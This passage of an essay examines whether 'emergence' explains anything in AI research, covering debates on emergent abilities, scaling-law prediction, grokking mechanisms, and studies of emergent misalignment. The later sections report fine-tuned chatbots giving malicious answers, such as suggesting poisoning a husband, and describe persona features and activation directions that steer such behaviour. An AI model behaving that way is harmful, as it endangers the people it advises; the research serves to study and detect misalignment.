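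They also deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks. They got a similar result by giving credit only when a network classified every handwritten character in a sequence correctly.

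This explanation is good by Yudkowsky's standard. It identifies specific factors (the accuracy on each token, the length of the answer and the scoring rule) and predicts what will happen when any of them changes. It explains the shape of the curve, but not how a network adds numbers or why it gets more tokens right as it grows.

Schaeffer went further when he spoke to Stanford HAI for *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*. He said there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". That is an older meaning of emergence, and his results don't bear on it. Even if a network learned to add gradually, none of its artificial neurons could add alone. The paper itself said only that some claimed emergent abilities seem to be mirages, and that language models might still have real ones.

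### Wei's answers

Wei replied to this and other criticisms in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023). He mainly argued that people often care about exact matches. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and it isn't clear how much credit 37 should get. That is a good reason to keep measuring exact matches, but it doesn't show that anything changed abruptly inside the model, which is what Schaeffer and colleagues had questioned.

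His stronger answer was that smoother scoring doesn't always remove the jump. On a task of converting text from the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself bends sharply. Performance on some BIG-Bench tasks still jumps under scoring rules that give partial credit. On other tasks, models get worse as they grow and then suddenly get much better, which a steady rise in accuracy per token can't produce.

Other critics had attributed the sudden jumps to the graphs, which usually show model size on a logarithmic scale. Wei redrew the arithmetic results on a linear scale and still found a jump between 7 and 13 billion parameters. He accepted that performance might look continuous if researchers trained models of every possible size. Even then, he argued, they couldn't predict from the flat part of the curve at what size the rise would begin.

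Wei also conceded that his definition fits most tasks in an uninteresting way, because a model with one or two parameters can't do anything. This is close to Yudkowsky's complaint that the usual definition of emergence covers everything larger than a quark. Wei mentioned a helpful suggestion by the linguist Tal Linzen to specify how large the failing models have to be.

Wei said he would take a smoother measure seriously if researchers could use it to predict exact-match scores. In 2023, he knew of no substantial evidence that they could.

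### Attempts to predict the jumps

Two years later, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) still described these abilities as abrupt and hard to predict from smaller models. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* again presented their suddenness as contested. But by then researchers had learned a good deal about when such predictions fail.

Attempts to predict a larger model's performance on a task from the results of smaller models often fail. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, it jumped, got worse, went up and down, or showed no clear trend. The experimental setup also mattered. On a test of common sense, models in one study improved and then got worse, while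 those in another study, which used a different number of answer choices, improved smoothly. So a claim that an ability emerges at a certain size may reflect the particular test as much as the model.

Some researchers have had more success by plotting ability against loss instead of size. When two models trained on the same data reach the same loss, they tend to have the same abilities, even if one is much larger. Lourie and colleagues rely on this in their 2026 paper, and note that it holds even when people can't predict what the abilities will be. A researcher can therefore look for the loss at which an ability appears, but can't determine it only from models that haven't yet reached that loss.

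Luck in training is another source of jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small networks at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, one of networks that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one of networks that had failed. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. A researcher who trains one model at each size will usually see something close to the most common result.

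The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error, so scoring alone can't explain them. There was also a real threshold at three layers, where good results appeared abruptly. Wei and colleagues had suggested this kind of requirement. However, the threshold came at a smaller size than the jump in the most common result.

Researchers found similar clusters in a real language model, Qwen2.5, after randomizing its last layers with 80 different seeds and retraining each copy on a mixture that was 10% multiple-choice questions. Some of the copies with half a billion parameters scored near zero, while others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All the copies with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or better. The copies near zero hadn't learned to answer in the right format, so the skill that jumped was fairly modest. Nobody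 has trained hundreds of full-sized models from scratch to see if they cluster too, because it would cost far too much.

The best evidence that researchers can predict these jumps comes from *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026). When small models score near zero on a hard test, there is nothing to extrapolate from, so the researchers gradually made the test easier. In one version, they combined the small model's choice of each token with that of a stronger model that had the worked solution in its prompt, and varied how much influence the stronger model had. With enough help, even weak models got some answers right. The researchers then fitted a single curve relating scores to both model size and amount of help, and used it to predict how a much larger model would score without help.

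They tried this on school mathematics problems. They predicted the largest model's score, 25.9%, to within 3 percentage points, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, their method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case the ordinary method predicted a score close to 100% when the true score was 12%, and theirs was off by 3 points.

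The method needs worked solutions and several training runs at each size. With only one run per size, the average error on the school problems rose from 3.3 points to 10.2, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding about luck. The researchers already had the large model's score, so they tested the method on held-back data and did not announce a forecast in advance.

Even so, their result shows that the small models contained enough information to predict the large model's ability to solve these problems, though they could barely solve them themselves. Wei and colleagues had linked an ability's absence in small models with its unpredictability. The result fits Hempel and Oppenheim's view that a property can stop being emergent when scientists find a better theory. The new curve predicts the score but, like the old ones, doesn't describe how any of the models solve a problem.

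Predictions based on size or computation can also go out of date. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 versions of models to estimate the best score that developers could expect from a given amount of computation. They fitted their curves to older models and checked them on newer ones. On four of six tests, the share of newer models within the predicted limit differed from the expected share by less than 2%. In mathematical reasoning, however, developers kept getting better results from the same computation, so anyone who had named the amount at which mathematical ability emerges would have had to keep revising it.

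### Looking for a change inside the network

Krakauer and colleagues argue that AI researchers can't establish emergence just by finding a sudden jump in performance or a surprising ability. They think researchers should also have to show that the network has formed new coarse-grained variables, which would predict its behaviour without the details of individual parameters. This change doesn't have to be abrupt, so a network could show emergence in their sense even if everything Schaeffer and colleagues found is correct.

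They give a good example of a jump without emergence. A computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds the last piece of code, and then work perfectly, but nobody would call that sudden improvement emergent. They also question Wei and colleagues' comparison with phase transitions. Physicists can raise the temperature of water and change nothing else, but "scale" in a language model stands for billions of parameters and a vast, varied collection of text.

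"Large Language Models and Emergence: A Complex Systems Perspective" distinguishes two kinds of emergence because of the text that language models are trained on. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple parts follow simple rules and produce something complicated. For example, a quartz crystal generates a voltage when squeezed, although nobody designed its atoms to do this. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system takes in complicated information from its surroundings, as brains, economies and language models do. Training adjusts every parameter of a language model individually, so an impressive ability may be something developers put in through the training data. On this view, a researcher who calls the ability emergent has to describe both the small-scale mechanism and the large-scale pattern it produces.

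Krakauer and colleagues discuss one candidate, Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues consider this promising but incomplete, because later work suggested that the representation was a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves.

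This standard resembles Yudkowsky's, but Krakauer and colleagues don't cite him. They build on Anderson and complexity science. Schaeffer and colleagues don't cite him either, whereas Cannell was answering him directly. The two standards give different results in some cases. Suppose someone explained exactly how a language model adds, but the explanation needed millions of separate rules and had no useful summary. Yudkowsky would have the mechanism he asked for and wouldn't care whether anyone called it emergent. Krakauer and colleagues would accept that the model can add but deny that the ability is emergent.

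## Replacing the word with a mechanism in interpretability research

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the kind of evidence Krakauer and colleagues wanted, which comes from inside the network. They try to identify the computations that produce a trained network's behaviour. They have done this almost completely for a tiny network that adds numbers, and only partly for chatbots that turn malicious after training on bad code. In both cases, researchers had first observed something surprising and called it emergent.

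### A network that adds by turning

In grokking, a small network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for thousands of training steps, and then suddenly gets them right. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied this in networks that learn clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because the count starts again after 12. Their clock had 113 hours, which gives 12,769 possible sums. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30% of the sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on the others stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it rose to nearly 100%.

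The network turned out to add by combining rotations. On an ordinary clock, 9 is a turn of 270° and 5 is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of an angle and combines them with an identity that many people learn at school:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w is how far the hand turns for each unit. The network then computes cos(w(a + b − c)) for every possible answer c. This value is highest when c is correct, because turning back by c then returns the hand to its starting point.

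A single clock can't clearly separate the right answer from some wrong ones, so the network uses five. Adding 1 to a number moves their hands by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places respectively, out of 113 on each dial. On the first clock, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 out of 1, because 8 × 14 is 112, one place short of a full turn. On the second clock, the same answer scores −0.99. If all five clocks count equally, the wrong answer's total is about 1.4, while the right answer gets 5.

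Such a specific account could easily have been wrong, and Nanda and colleagues tested it by interfering with the network. The loss became much higher when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five. When they erased the sines and cosines that the last layer uses, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. They replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with simple formulas built from sines and cosines, and the loss rose by only 3%.

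They then used the mechanism to analyse training. Restricted loss measures how well the network does with only the five clocks, and excluded loss measures how well it does on its training examples without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training examples. Over the next 8,000, it relied increasingly on the clocks, even for sums it had memorised, but its loss on new sums barely changed. Weight decay (a setting that keeps shrinking the parameters) then removed the memorised answers, and the loss on new sums suddenly fell.

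Smoother scoring removed many of the jumps that Schaeffer and colleagues studied, but it wouldn't remove this one, because the loss itself drops abruptly. Still, most of the mechanism had formed in the network before anyone could see the improvement. Researchers can also use the account to work out what to change. Networks trained with less weight decay took much longer to generalise, and without weight decay or something similar they never did.

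Nanda and colleagues still couldn't predict when the jump would come. Their two measures can be computed only after training, because a researcher has to know which five frequencies the finished network uses. The team calls grokking emergent, but deleting the word, as Yudkowsky suggested, wouldn't change any of their predictions.

Later researchers have tested how far the account extends. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applied the approach to other mathematical operations, and *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treated grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce quite different mechanisms for the same sums, so one network may not use the method found in another.

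Multiplication looked much messier than addition until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that researchers had been analysing it with the wrong tool. The network turns multiplication into addition by treating numbers as powers and adding the exponents. On a clock with 7 hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* also shows that a network can seem to have no simple mechanism only because researchers haven't found the right description. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) used the known mechanism to redesign the network. The redesign removed freedom the network could use to memorise, and was expected to let it skip the long delay before generalising.

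### Chatbots trained on bad code

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident and published the finding in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on a small dataset of 6,000 examples. Each example paired an ordinary coding request with code that had a security flaw, and nothing in the text mentioned the flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When the researchers gave it a prompt about having had enough of a husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze.

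This happened about 20% of the time on a small set of selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The original GPT-4o almost never did it. In newer models the rate reached about 50%.

The controls, which the authors and referees discuss in the journal *Nature*'s *Peer Review File*, rule out some simple explanations:

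- When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a harmless reason, such as a computer security class, the same code didn't make the model misaligned.
- A "jailbroken" model, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, behaved very differently and gave far fewer malicious answers to innocent questions.
- Number sequences with ugly associations, such as 666, also caused misalignment, but numbers that GPT-4o had produced without a malicious instruction didn't.
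- The effect also appeared in models that had never had safety training, so it can't just be safety training wearing off.

One referee called the word "emergent" hype and asked for something like "narrow-to-wide misalignment". The authors answered that other papers already used the name. The referee then cited Krakauer and colleagues and told the authors not to make *Nature* "complicit in this confusion". They responded by citing Wei and colleagues' 2022 definition, which compares larger models with smaller ones.

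That defence is fairly weak. Betley's team found less misalignment in smaller OpenAI models, and almost none in GPT-4o mini. But Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, used examples of subtly bad advice and found the effect in every model they tested, including one with only half a billion parameters. The data seems to have a large influence on whether a small model shows the effect.

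The referee was right that "narrow-to-wide" would tell readers more. But the authors weren't making the mistake Yudkowsky describes, because they used "emergent" to label a surprising result, not to explain it. Owain Evans, who leads the group, told Quanta Magazine that they didn't have a full explanation, and other researchers immediately started looking for one.

### A toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the model's internal activity into about two million features, few of which are active at once. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had grown most during fine-tuning, artificially strengthened each one to see whether the model misbehaved, and kept the ten with the strongest effect. The most powerful,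 which they named "toxic persona", is most active on passages where morally questionable characters speak. Several of the others are linked to sarcasm.

Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. A toxic or sarcastic character is more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening that character helps the model match the bad examples and also brings out the character's other habits.

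People can act on this account, which makes it better than saying only that a model is malicious because it has a malicious persona. That explanation would be as empty as Molière's dormitive potency. Strengthening the toxic feature made an ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The feature also served as an early warning, rising noticeably when only 5% of the examples were bad. The usual tests found no misalignment until 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

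Wang and colleagues also found that about 120 examples of secure code almost completely restored the model's good behaviour. This is useful, but someone could have tried it without knowing anything about personas. Such quick recoveries may also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained another model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice, and it seemed to recover within 40 examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared once they made the lengths similar. They did reproduce emergent misalignment itself.

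In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended the persona account to four openly available models and traced the features to web documents about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Neither team has explained in detail how the features produce particular answers, and Wang and colleagues say that this may require studying circuits. Their task was also easier than finding unknown problems, because they already knew which misbehaviour to look for.

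### Why a narrow lesson is hard to learn

Soligo and colleagues used a simpler method. They averaged a model's internal activity over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned answers. The difference is a direction, which is a list of 5,120 numbers in a model with 14 billion parameters. Adding this direction to a normal model's activity made its answers malicious, and removing it from misaligned models made their answers normal again, even in models fine-tuned on other kinds of bad data. Directions from different models had a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

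*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing the direction at every layer cut one model's misalignment from 17% to 0.25%. It also notes that all the fine-tuned models started from the same released model, which may partly explain why they ended up so similar. The direction was almost unrelated to the change fine-tuning made to the parameters (cosine 0.04), so researchers may have found where misalignment shows up without finding where training introduced it. A shared direction also doesn't imply shared components, and *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026) still described it as unclear whether separately trained models use the same ones to misbehave.

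A direction also doesn't explain why a model would learn to be bad in general when its training only requires bad medical advice. In a forum post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner and Soligo tried to train a model that was bad at medicine and nothing else. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work. They succeeded only when they penalised the model for changing its answers on those subjects. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to general questions.

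This narrow model needed larger parameter changes than the general one, fitted the medical examples less well, and deteriorated faster when the researchers added noise. When they removed the penalty and kept training, it became generally misaligned again. So ordinary training tends towards the general solution because that solution is more efficient and more stable.

A commenter suggested that giving bad advice about everything is easier for a model than giving bad advice only about medicine, because the narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others. If someone asks about jaw pain, it might be only 95% sure that the question is medical, and it would then have to hedge slightly. A model that always gives bad advice never hedges, so it matches the bad examples better. Someone could test this by checking whether the narrow model is less confident in its bad advice when a question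 seems less medical. Another commenter doubted that models are unsure often enough for this to matter.

Turner and Soligo still don't know why "be bad" is such a compact concept in a language model. Soligo and colleagues also admit they haven't checked whether their measures of efficiency and stability can predict how a new model will generalise.

### Ordinary generalisation

Another commenter on LessWrong disliked the word "emergent" and didn't think the phenomenon needed a special name. In the commenter's view, fine-tuning pushes a model towards its training examples and, less strongly, towards anything similar. Bad medical advice is close to bad relationship advice, while insecure code is further away, so training on insecure code should cause less trouble. The commenter joked that people could just as well talk about "emergent sportiness", since models trained on extreme-sports advice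 bring up sport elsewhere.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured something very close to this. They took a model before fine-tuning and calculated how far its internal representation of each test question was from the centre of the training examples. The closer a question was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This somewhat overstates the relationship, because they averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time, which hides differences between individual questions. But the distance does predict how malicious the answers will be, and it can be calculated before training.

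Format also affects misalignment. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026), a researcher notes a similar earlier finding by Betley and colleagues, whose model misbehaved more when a question looked like the training data.

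These results count against both of the other accounts. Li and colleagues found that the shared direction didn't carry over between advice and code. In one model, removing its own misalignment direction cut the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. They also told ordinary models to act evil and found no consistent link between distance and malice, so fine-tuning doesn't simply activate the same evil character. A persona may be part of the cause, but it can't explain which questions trigger it.

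The evidence partly supports the commenter's account. It correctly implied that training a model on malicious answers wouldn't make it comply with harmful requests, and Rao and colleagues found little change on a standard test of such requests. But the commenter also suspected that bad behavior spreads so easily because of safety training, which fits poorly with the fact that some models became misaligned without it. Similarity to bad examples also can't fully explain misalignment, because *Position* (2026) found misalignment rates of 4.5% to 5.9% after training on odd but harmless preferences. In another LessWrong comment, Soligo wrote that whether emergent misalignment exists seems to depend on what people mean by "broad" or "emergent".

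Li and colleagues don't cite Yudkowsky, although their title recalls his "magical" exercise. Nanda and colleagues don't cite him either, and neither side mentions him in the *Nature* argument over the name. They all seem to have reached similar views without his posts.

### Studying models at several levels

In 2024, a LessWrong user questioned the focus on models' internals, arguing that interpretability researchers implicitly bet that they can explain a language model by understanding each of its parts. Someone with perfect knowledge of water molecules would still have to simulate a huge number of them to find out how water behaves in a new situation. This is weak emergence, and the user saw no reason why language models would be exempt. The user, who didn't mention Yudkowsky either, recommended studying models at every level, including how they behave in ordinary use, and combining the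 results. For example, psychologists' experiments on false memories gave neuroscientists something to look for in the brain.

The history of emergent misalignment supports this recommendation. Betley and colleagues found the effect by asking a chatbot questions, and researchers knew what to look for inside the model only after that. But the word "emergent" adds little to the argument, since researchers can't learn from it which levels to study or what they will find there.

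A commenter compared the situation to medicine. Researchers have found most drugs by trial and error, but they needed detailed knowledge of cells to develop mRNA vaccines. If humanity has only one chance to get a very powerful AI right, the commenter would prefer to know how it works. The post's author agreed but wouldn't bet humanity's future on a vaccine nobody had tested in practice. I think most engineers would say both are right, because knowing the mechanism helps them decide what to test, and the results show whether their account of it was complete.

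A high-level regularity can meet Yudkowsky's standard without describing any circuits, as scaling laws do. Li and colleagues' distance measure also meets the standard, although it doesn't describe how a model produces a malicious answer. Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that such claims can be more certain than detailed ones. People can be sure that DeepMind's AlphaGo is good at Go, while any theory of how it picks its moves might be wrong.

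A regularity has the disadvantage that it's hard to know where it will stop holding. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, the model's malice changed a lot and distance no longer predicted it. They had to fit a new measure using answers from the misaligned models themselves, and they don't yet know why the old one failed.
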